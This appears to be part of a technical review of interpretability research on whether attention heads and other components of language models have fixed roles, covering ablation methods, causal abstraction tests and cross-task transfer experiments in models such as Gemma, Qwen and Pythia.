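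The study gives good evidence that different relations use many of the same heads and that removing them has a similar effect on the answer, but much less evidence that each head performs the same operation for every relation. Zheng and Shi ablate heads in groups without examining what each one attends to or writes, and they acknowledge that ablation doesn't fully reveal how the model resolves the competition between the two answers.

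### When the same heads respond to different facts

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* is the most direct challenge to the idea that components have fixed roles. Mohapatra and Bassett chose a few heads in advance and compared their behaviour across tasks to test whether each head keeps the same operation and content. Because they chose the heads beforehand, the presence of the same heads in both tasks is not a finding.

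Each prompt describes three connections between made-up names, A→B, B→C and A→C, as present or absent. In one task, the question is whether both A→B and B→C are present, which would make a path from A to C. In another, it is whether the direct connection A→C is present. Both tasks use the same facts, so if A→B and B→C are present and A→C is absent, the answer is "true" in the first task and "false" in the second.

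Mohapatra and Bassett studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each, they selected three heads at increasing depths (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the residual stream. They measured two things at the last position of the prompt.

Influence measures how much pushing an earlier site $i$ moves a later site $j$. The researchers found the direction in which each site's activation differs between the two tasks. They then pushed the head's output two standard deviations forwards and, in a separate run, two standard deviations backwards:

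$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{4}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the later site's positions along its own task direction after the two pushes, also measured in standard deviations. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, the influence is 0.05. The model runs normally between the two sites, so the effect can pass through other components.

Importance is the fall in the logit difference when the researchers mean-ablate the site. A head can strongly influence a later head but have little importance if the later head's response doesn't affect the answer.

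In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question more than doubled H1's influence on H3, from 0.011 to 0.024, while its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to 0.001. These effects are small. Even at 0.024, pushing H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by only about a fortieth of a standard deviation.

### Comparing the profiles

To summarise the changes, Mohapatra and Bassett treated the six influence values for each task as a vector and calculated the angle between the two tasks' vectors. They did the same for the four importance values. An angle of 0° means that the values have the same proportions in both tasks, even if their overall size differs.

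The influence angle was larger than the importance angle in all four models where both were measured, by 30° in Gemma-2-9B, 14° in Llama-3.1-8B, 12° in Qwen3-14B and less than 1° in Falcon-H1-7B. A head's effects on other components therefore seem to change more between tasks than its importance does.

However, the importance vectors include the residual stream site, which accounts for 97.8–99.95% of their squared length. Replacing the residual stream does far more damage than replacing one head, so including it can hide large changes among the heads. Suppose two heads have importances of 1 and 0 in one task and 0 and 1 in the other, while the residual site has an importance of 10 in both. The angle between the two tasks' vectors is about 8° with the residual site and 90° without it.

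Mohapatra and Bassett therefore also compared the three heads alone, and the results were mixed:

| Model | Influence angle, heads only | Importance angle, heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5° | 1.2° |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.9° | 9.4° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5° | 4.9° |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 8.5° | 12.7° |

For heads, the evidence that influence changes more than importance is weak. Influence changes more in two of the four models, importance changes more in the other two, and the confidence intervals for all four differences include zero. In Gemma, the influence angle falls from about 34° to 0.5°, so almost all of the change in pattern was in the heads' effects on the residual site.

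### Switching the task inside the model

The researchers found a much clearer change in what the heads respond to in an experiment with two simpler questions. With A→B as Fact 1 and B→C as Fact 2, the questions were "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two questions, from the position of the fact number to the end of the prompt. They added this average to the residual stream before layer 12 while the written question was still about Fact 1.

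With this edit, and with the reverse edit on the other question, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered the question they had not been asked. Each model changed its answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had opposite answers, and kept the right answer on all 512 where the answers were the same. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers.

To see what H2 and H3 responded to, the team changed one fact at a time from absent to present and measured the squared change in each head's output. A fact's response share is the squared change it caused divided by the total for all three facts. The table shows the average squared changes when the written question asks about Fact 1, before and after the edit.

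| Head | Response to Fact 1 | Response to Fact 2 | Rise in Fact 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 | 79 points |
| Gemma H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 | 97 points |
| Qwen H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 | 69 points |
| Qwen H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 | 92 points |

The same heads work on different content after the edit. The label "reports whether A→B is present" would be correct for Gemma's H3 on only one of the two questions.

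But the heads' operation may not have changed. Gemma's H3 responds to Fact 2 after the edit almost exactly as strongly as it responded to Fact 1 before. The label "carries the answer to the current question" would fit both cases, since such a head has to respond to a different fact when the question changes. The selection method makes this explanation more likely, because Mohapatra and Bassett looked for heads whose activations differed between prompts with true and false answers.

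Other heads switched too. The team scored every head from −1 to 1 for how far the edit moved its response towards the other fact. Across the heads in nine late layers of each model, the median was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. The edit changes the residual stream that all these heads read from, so many of them may simply be receiving a different fact. Restoring H2 or H3 alone to its output from before the edit reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. H2 and H3 are good indicators of which question the model is answering, but neither has much effect on the answer on its own.

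### Does a head's output have the same effect?

A head could keep responding to the relevant fact while later components use its output differently. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2 in two directions, recorded how H3 changed, and built a linear map that predicts the change in H3 from the push to H2. They built one map before the edit and another after it. They then changed H2's output to what it would have been if one fact were different, and used the maps to predict H3's response.

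In Gemma, the map for the current condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps, but in Qwen it had only 5.0% less. Qwen's map also predicted changes in H3 poorly, with only 19% less error than predicting no change, compared with 82% less for Gemma's map. The same change at H2 therefore has a noticeably different effect on H3 when Gemma is answering a different question, but the evidence for Qwen is much weaker.

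The team found a similar effect without changing the question. They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks and asked the models whether two connections were both present. If one is absent, changing the other cannot affect the answer. The researchers added the same vector to H2's output when a connection could affect the answer and when it could not. H3's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when it could. After they subtracted the effect of scrambled vectors, though, the increase in Gemma appeared for only one of the two connections.

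These experiments come closest to showing that the operation itself depends on the task, at least if we count a head's effect on later components as part of its role. A label such as "carries the answer to the current question" describes what H2 responds to in both conditions, but not how H3 will use that information.

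## Does an importance score tell you what a node does?

Removing a node can make a model fail at a task even if the node's job is not specific to that task. Jonas and Kording demonstrated the problem on a device that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated a 1970s chip, the MOS 6502, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped all three games, some made no difference, and some stopped only one game. Judging by the damage alone, you would conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", although no transistor's function is specific to one game.

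The chip has no parts dedicated to a single game. A transistor is a switch, and groups of transistors do simple jobs such as adding two binary digits. Donkey Kong needed something that the other two games didn't. The experiment measured importance correctly, but it was a mistake to name a transistor's function after the task. Testing a fourth game could have changed a transistor's label without changing the chip.

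An attention head or neuron can have a recognisable role in a model but make no difference to the task, or contribute to it in a way that ablation fails to detect.

### Heads that fit a role but don't matter

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, picked heads by their attention patterns and then tested whether the model's accuracy depended on them. Xu used Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. For IOI, Xu looked for heads that fit four of the roles Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small. For example, Xu counted a head as a name mover if it attended from the last position to the right name more than to the wrong one. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu mean-ablated each group of heads.

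| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Head 13.1 in Pythia has the sharpest name mover pattern of any head in the three models, attending about 20 times as much to the right name as to the wrong one, but removing it and four similar heads slightly improved accuracy. The induction heads barely mattered in any model, although they belong to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

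The importance of a group also varied between tasks. Removing Pythia's previous token heads lowered accuracy by 28 points on continuing ordered lists, such as days of the week, but had no effect on Greater Than. Removing OLMoE's previous token heads lowered accuracy by 58 points on ordered lists and 6 on Greater Than, but raised it by 26 on IOI. OLMoE already gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.6% of IOI prompts, and its accuracy was low because it often predicted some other word, so the gain probably doesn't mean that it got better at choosing between the names.

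Measuring only accuracy can also miss an effect. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy was almost unchanged because the right name still usually had the higher logit.

Xu claims that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task had the same most important group with a similar effect. This is slightly overstated, because previous token heads were the most important group in both OLMo (−32) and OLMoE (−38) on prompts that ask which city a person lives in. Xu also found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher on only 57% of the study's IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so the two IOI tests are not directly comparable. But the comparison between the three larger models doesn't depend on GPT-2 and is good evidence that an attention pattern doesn't determine a head's importance.

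### Roles that ablation hides

Pythia's name movers may matter more than the table suggests. Xu argues that earlier layers determine the answer before these heads act, so the heads only attend to the name already determined. However, removing the name movers and S-inhibition heads together caused a 53-point drop, and the logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47. The separate effects add up to only 26 points. The model therefore seems to need what the name movers contribute only when the S-inhibition heads are removed.

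A model can lose a head that contributes to its output and still perform well in either of two ways. Several heads may already do the same job, with any one of them being enough. Dutta and colleagues (2024) found something like this in Llama-2 7B, where several parallel routes write the answer during step-by-step reasoning. Or other heads may change what they do after the head is removed, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this self-repair the Hydra effect, and Makou and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that models rarely depend on a single route.

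Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the right answer, and removing it causes backup heads to add 2.8. Ablation then gives the head an importance of 0.2, which is how much the model loses without it. Path patching, which holds the later heads at their original outputs, would give 3, which is what the head contributes in the intact model. Both numbers are correct, but only the second bears directly on the head's role.

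### Nodes that the model needs for almost everything

A node can also look specialised when the model relies on it for most of its predictions. For ordered lists, Xu chose heads that attend from the last item to itself, the pattern expected of successor heads. In OLMo, the top five were all in layer 0, the layer that first processes the tokens. Removing them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. This is weaker evidence that they work out the next item than it looks, because removing five random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18. Most of the damage seems to come from losing any five heads in that layer.

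Early MLP blocks may be important for a similar reason, since every later component can read what they add to the residual stream. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks in general appear in circuits for very different tasks. A block that converts raw token embeddings into a more useful form would be essential for IOI even if it did nothing specific to names.

Attention sinks are harder to interpret. By Xu's criterion, they make up 54% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 68% in OLMoE and 78% in OLMo. In the city task, a prompt might be "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu selected the five heads that attended most selectively to the right city. In Pythia, four of these were mainly attention sinks, and removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Xu suggests that what these heads normally write as sinks had been interfering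 with the answer. When Xu excluded sinks from the selection, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy by 16 points.

Excluding sinks didn't work in OLMo. All five of its selected heads were mainly sinks, and removing them lowered accuracy by 27 points. Individually, three helped the model, one hindered it and one had no effect. Removing the five best non-sink heads changed accuracy by less than a point. So knowing that a head is usually a sink doesn't tell you whether it will help, hinder or have no effect on a particular task.

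### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers have also disagreed about which heads let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model can answer "slow" without any change to its weights. This is called few-shot or in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in this ability, although it defined them by a much narrower behaviour, copying repeated sequences. Literal copying can't explain the antonym example, because "slow" doesn't appear in the prompt.

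*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed another mechanism, in which some heads write a vector representing the whole task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this function vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their prefix-matching scores. To find function vector heads, they used an intervention:

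1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as antonyms.
2. Take another prompt for the task and shuffle the answers in its examples ("hot: small, big: cold"), so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace the head's output on this prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In symbols, the score for head $a$ is

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

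where $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the head's average output and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of heads. Adding it to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the models, though not in Pythia-2.8B.

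The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related. In most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. These results fit a finding in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that several GPT-J heads with large effects attended to the example answers, as induction heads might, but didn't show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

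Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated each group and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing either group reduced accuracy, but removing the function vector heads reduced it more. To separate the groups, they repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. In Pythia-70M, the two groups mattered about equally.

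The result depends on what counts as in-context learning. Earlier work measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in the models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models. A head's measured importance can therefore differ between studies that use the same name for different abilities.

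The comparison is also uneven because the function vector score is itself an importance score. It measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention. Heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are likely to matter on others. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on different tasks from the ones they used for ablation, so their result does show that the heads' importance carries over to new tasks. But "function vector head" only partly describes a role. It means that the head's average output helps the model do the task, without explaining how the head works out the task from the examples.

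Yin and Steinhardt's analysis of Pythia training checkpoints suggests that roles can change during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which later fell. None of the final induction heads had earlier been function vector heads. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads to other uses.

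Driving a task is also different from representing it consistently. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares function vectors with "concept vectors" and reports that the heads with a causal effect are largely separate from those that encode a concept in the same way across prompt formats. For example, a head might represent "opposite" identically in a list of examples and in a multiple-choice question, yet have little effect on the answer because later components get that information elsewhere.

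### Different circuits can do the same thing

Makou and colleagues tested whether a model uses different mechanisms when two methods or datasets rank its nodes differently. In their sequence-copying task, the model has to repeat the word that followed an earlier sequence. They drew three samples of words from each of four frequency ranges and three from a mixture of all four, then extracted a circuit for each sample from each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They used ACDC, which tests each connection between nodes and removes it if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold.

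In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency ranges shared 37% of all the connections found in at least one of them. Two circuits from the same range shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction.

To see whether the differences mattered, the team started with a core of connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections they call specific to one frequency range and tested the combined set on every range. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the range the added connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other ranges was 81–97% as large as on the original range.

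It isn't entirely clear which connections the test added. The paper defines the specific connections as those found in only one condition, but elsewhere it reports that such connections contribute almost nothing. The gains also match the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit in every model, so the test probably added every circuit connection outside the core. If so, the test shows that whole circuits carry over between ranges, which still supports the main claim.

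The common core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the models above 70 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency ranges scored 92% on the two higher ones, but the reverse scored only 72%. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuits for rarer words being larger.

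Their tests might have missed a real difference in mechanism, so they built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pairing. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

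The team then ran the same circuit analysis on the six models. Repeated circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and adding the connections for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as different as copying and recall. It might still miss a subtler difference, such as the same heads passing different signals along the same connections.

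Redundancy explains how different circuits can do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and either is enough. If a pruning method tests A first, it removes A because B still copies the name, and then it has to keep B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. A is therefore unimportant or essential depending on the order, although it computes the same thing in both cases.

Small differences between datasets can have the same effect when a connection's importance is close to the threshold. When Makou and colleagues ranked the connections by another method, 59–84% of those specific to one range fell outside a circuit of the same size, while those in the common core ranked well inside it. The nodes varied less than the connections. The common core included 48–91% of each circuit's nodes, so circuits with different connections may still share many heads and MLP blocks.

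### How the replacement value changes importance

The value used to replace an ablated node's output can change both the size of importance scores and how nodes rank. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information the node was carrying, while spoofing adds misleading information, for example by making later components respond as if the prompt contained a different name. An ordinary ablation score includes both, although only deletion reflects what the model loses without the node.

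Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the node's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the node fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular one. No other replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than $a^*$, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation (which uses the node's output on a randomly chosen prompt) must come from spoofing.

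In an invented example, two nodes each write a single number. Node A writes 4 on two thirds of prompts and 10 on the rest, while node B always writes 8. For simplicity, the loss is the distance between the replacement value and the value the node would have written.

| Replacement | Loss for node A | Loss for node B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 0 |
| Resample | 2.7 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 2.0 | 0 |

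B looks like the more important node under zero ablation but doesn't matter at all under any of the others. The model depends on B's usual output, but that output contains no information about the prompt. The same could be true of an attention sink that writes nearly the same vector everywhere. A's mean is 6, a value it never writes, whereas its optimal constant is 4, its most common output.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared these methods for every attention head and MLP block. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured with the older methods therefore came from spoofing.

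The choice of ablation method also changed how the nodes ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a node's output with its value on the same sentence with different names. The correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

The choice of replacement value can even change whether a published circuit looks good. Under the older ablation methods, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found IOI circuit and 84–85% lower loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, so the hand-found circuit looks much closer to the best available.

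Optimal ablation doesn't fully remove spoofing, because any constant may still pass information to later components. Training many constants together could also help a circuit more than removing the other nodes would. In IOI, for example, the constants might raise the logits of names in general. A low loss would then be partly due to the constants.

### What importance can rule out

Importance scores are still useful because they give researchers a shortlist of nodes whose roles are worth testing. Checking every head and neuron for every possible role would be impractical, even in GPT-2 small. However, the shortlist may leave out nodes with good backups unless researchers also remove nodes in groups.

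Comparing several scores for the same node can rule out some roles. If zero ablation of a head destroys IOI performance but mean ablation over prompts with different names has no effect, the head is unlikely to be the model's only source of information about which name to choose. If removing a head reduces the logit difference without changing accuracy, the head affects the margin but doesn't decide the answer alone. A head whose removal raises the right answer's logit is unlikely to be a name mover, even if it attends strongly to names.

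Comparing scores across tasks also helps rule out possible roles. Pythia 1B's previous token heads are crucial for IOI, useful for ordered lists and unnecessary for Greater Than, so they don't provide something that every prediction needs. They might pass on the previous token's identity, its position or both. Removing the heads destroys all of that information at once, so the drop in performance can't show which part the model was using.

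## What evidence is enough to assign a node a role?

Researchers can test a node's proposed role by changing one piece of information in its activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Causal abstraction turns this test into a formal standard. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, matches each of its variables with a node or group of nodes, and swaps activations between inputs. A node plays the role of a variable if swapping the node's activation always has the same effect on the network's output as swapping the variable's value has on the algorithm's output.

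Such a swap is an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output.

### A worked example with three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the standard with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $s = x + y$, stores it at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. The test goes as follows:

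1. Run the algorithm on (4, 5, 6) and save $s$, which is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3), but set $s$ to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at $L$ with its activation on (4, 5, 6).
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

One successful test isn't enough to show that a node holds $x + y$. If a model adds three numbers, copying $x + y$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) would give 12, but so would copying $x + z$ or $y + z$, because each number is 3 higher in the second input. Taking the activation from (2, 4, 7) instead distinguishes all the possibilities, because the three numbers then rise by 1, 2 and 4, and each combination changes the output by a different amount.

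| What $L$ holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 13 |

The formal standard requires the network and the algorithm to give the same output after a swap for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the outputs match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an algorithm with 100% accuracy an exact abstraction of the network and one with lower accuracy an approximate abstraction.

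Geiger and colleagues argue that this is more informative than a probe or an importance score, because it shows both what information a location holds and how the network uses that information.

Perfect accuracy on a swapping test doesn't prove that a node has the role being tested. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10. At each layer, they searched the residual stream for directions that behaved like each possible partial sum. Up to layer 4, they could swap $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, so the model had not added anything yet. But an algorithm whose only variable is the total still scored 100% at those layers, because swapping a part of the stream that holds all three numbers makes the model output the other input's total, whether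 or not it has calculated that total yet. To claim that a node holds a sum, researchers also need to show that they can't swap the separate numbers there.

Between layers 4 and 11, each partial sum matched the model on only some swaps, and $x + y$ matched it on the most. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore let the algorithm vary with the input and found that explanations covering more inputs were less accurate.

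### How flexible can the matching be?

Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap by gradient descent. The method allows only linear directions, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They let the search apply any reversible transformation to a layer's activations before the swap and undo it afterwards.

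When given enough freedom, the search for a transformation that matches a network's activations to an algorithm reached 100% accuracy on IOI in randomly initialised language models, which have learned nothing. There is also a proof that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such transformation exists for any network and any algorithm. Roughly speaking, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input from its activation and rearrange the activation to suit the algorithm. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the transformation performs.

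Sutter and colleagues found that simpler transformations were enough to produce a good match as training progressed, so a good match with a simple transformation is still some evidence. However, they know of no principled way to decide how simple the transformation has to be. This problem arises when researchers assign a role to a learned direction within a node or layer. Swapping a head's whole output avoids it because no transformation has to be learned.

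### Four kinds of evidence

Most role claims rest on less than a full causal abstraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine:

| Evidence | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the head and see whether one family of prompts suffers more than the others |
| Decodability | Train a simple probe to read the family or the operation from the head's activation |
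| Same-prompt repair | Zero the head, then restore its own activation at some positions |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Move the head's activation into a prompt that requires a different operation |

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The five families of prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as odd and even, the order of dates, and clock times. Each had 25 prompts, and a sixth family of factual questions served as a control. For each model and family, Quirke zeroed attention heads one at a time and selected the five whose removal most harmed performance on that family relative to the others. Removing all five heads together mainly harmed performance on the intended family in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family.

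Same-prompt repair is weaker evidence of a head's role than it sounds. Restoring the head's own activation at every position undoes the ablation, so it would always repair all the damage. Restoring it at only some positions shows where in the text the head matters, but not what it contributes there.

With suitable controls, cross-prompt transfer comes closer to testing content. Suppose the target prompt is "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?", whose answer is 1:00. The table lists invented source prompts and the answer the model should give to the target prompt after each swap.

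| Source prompt | Its answer | Target's answer if the head carries the operation | Target's answer if the head carries the source's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different operation: "2 hours after 3:00" | 5:00 | 5:00 | 5:00 |
| Same computation: "1 hour before 6:00" | 5:00 | 1:00 | 5:00 |
| Same answer: "1 hour after 12:00" | 1:00 | 5:00 | 1:00 |

Only the two controls can distinguish between the explanations. If patching makes the source prompt's answer more likely by the same amount when both prompts require subtraction, the head has not transferred addition. Quirke also patched each prompt's own activation back into it to check that patching did no damage by itself, and counted a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer ranked first.

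### A head that passed three tests

The main example is head 0.0 in Qwen, from the clock time family. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making it about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop in any other family was 0.486. Restoring head 0.0 at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% at the answer positions.

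Quirke then moved the head's activation from time-addition prompts into time-subtraction prompts. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. It rose by 1.338 in a control where the source and target required the same operation, so the first increase isn't enough to show that the head carries the instruction to add. Impossible and wrongly formatted answers also became more likely. The head therefore seems to carry a broad mixture of information about the prompt.

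This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions. Its output probably includes the numbers in the question along with "before" or "after", so the swap transfers both. The control shows that the effect isn't specific to the operation, but the head may still carry information about it.

All eight of the head or head-set results in the main table that passed the repair test at prompt positions failed to transfer cleanly:

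| Model and family | Heads | Repair at prompt positions | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Larger rise with the same operation |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | Not needed |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.21 | Not needed |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.02 | Not needed |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | Not needed |
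| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 | Not needed |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Similar effect with the same comparison |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Similar effect with the same answer |

The decodability evidence is weaker than the rest. Probes identified the family of a prompt from the selected heads with 76–93% accuracy, but probes on randomly chosen heads from the same layers did at least as well. Identifying the family is also easier than identifying the operation. Quirke's summary gives the accuracy on operations for only two of the single heads in the table. It was 56% for Mistral's 25.12, where the choice is between "before" and "after", and 4% for Mistral's 8.1, where there are five kinds of comparison. There is little reason to expect a head to transfer an operation that a probe can barely read from it.

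The results are therefore good evidence that necessity and repair don't imply transfer, but weaker evidence that a head can clearly represent an operation and still fail to transfer it.

### The test on composed arithmetic

Another experiment gives stronger evidence on this point, although it concerns a direction in the residual stream rather than a head. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$ and found the average difference between its activations for plus and minus. A probe could easily read the operation from this direction. Adding the direction during generation should then make the model switch operations, for example answering 27 instead of 15 to $(7 - 2) \times 3$.

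The model gave the switched answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 10.9%, well below the 30% Quirke chose beforehand as the effect to look for. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$.

With multiplication, though, the edit clearly affected the output in only one of the two directions, so the zero in the other direction is weak evidence. Quirke also had no example of an edit at the same layer that switched the operation. The same experiment on Llama failed before any edit took place, so the finding applies only to Qwen.

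### Could the transfer test have missed a real effect?

A negative result is informative only if the test can detect transfer when it exists. Quirke checked this in two ways, with mixed results.

The first check used a function vector, which other researchers had shown could carry a task between prompts. When the target prompt didn't specify which comparison to make, adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt specified the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. The head experiments resembled this second case, because the target prompt kept its own instruction. A head that carries an operation could fail for the same reason, since other heads can still transmit the original instruction.

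For the other check, Quirke trained three small two-layer transformers to add and subtract, each with a different random seed. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the choice of operation as a compact signal that could override the prompt's instruction. In that model, editing the signal raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, while the best random edit of the same size reached 0.33. The other two models had no such signal to find, so they can't be used to check whether the test works.

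Mohapatra and Bassett's edit overrode a written question in larger models, but it changed the whole residual stream at several positions, not just one head's output.

Quirke also ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family. The experiments didn't test whether MLP blocks carry a portable signal, and they tried few groups of heads. The head results lack confidence intervals, and the prompts followed fixed templates. Quirke therefore claims that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, not that these models have no portable signal for an operation.

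### Does a role have to be portable?

A head can have the same role in every prompt even if its activation from one prompt is useless in any other. For example, "previous token head" is one of the most general role labels, but such a head's output depends on the tokens in the text, so moving that output to another prompt would bring over the wrong tokens. This could cause broad changes that aren't specific to any operation, much like those seen for head 0.0.

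The formal standard doesn't require this kind of portability either. In the three-number example, both inputs are addition problems, and a location that passes every swap between them holds $x + y$ even if moving the same activation into a multiplication problem would produce nonsense. Pîslar and colleagues go further by allowing the role to change between inputs within a single task.

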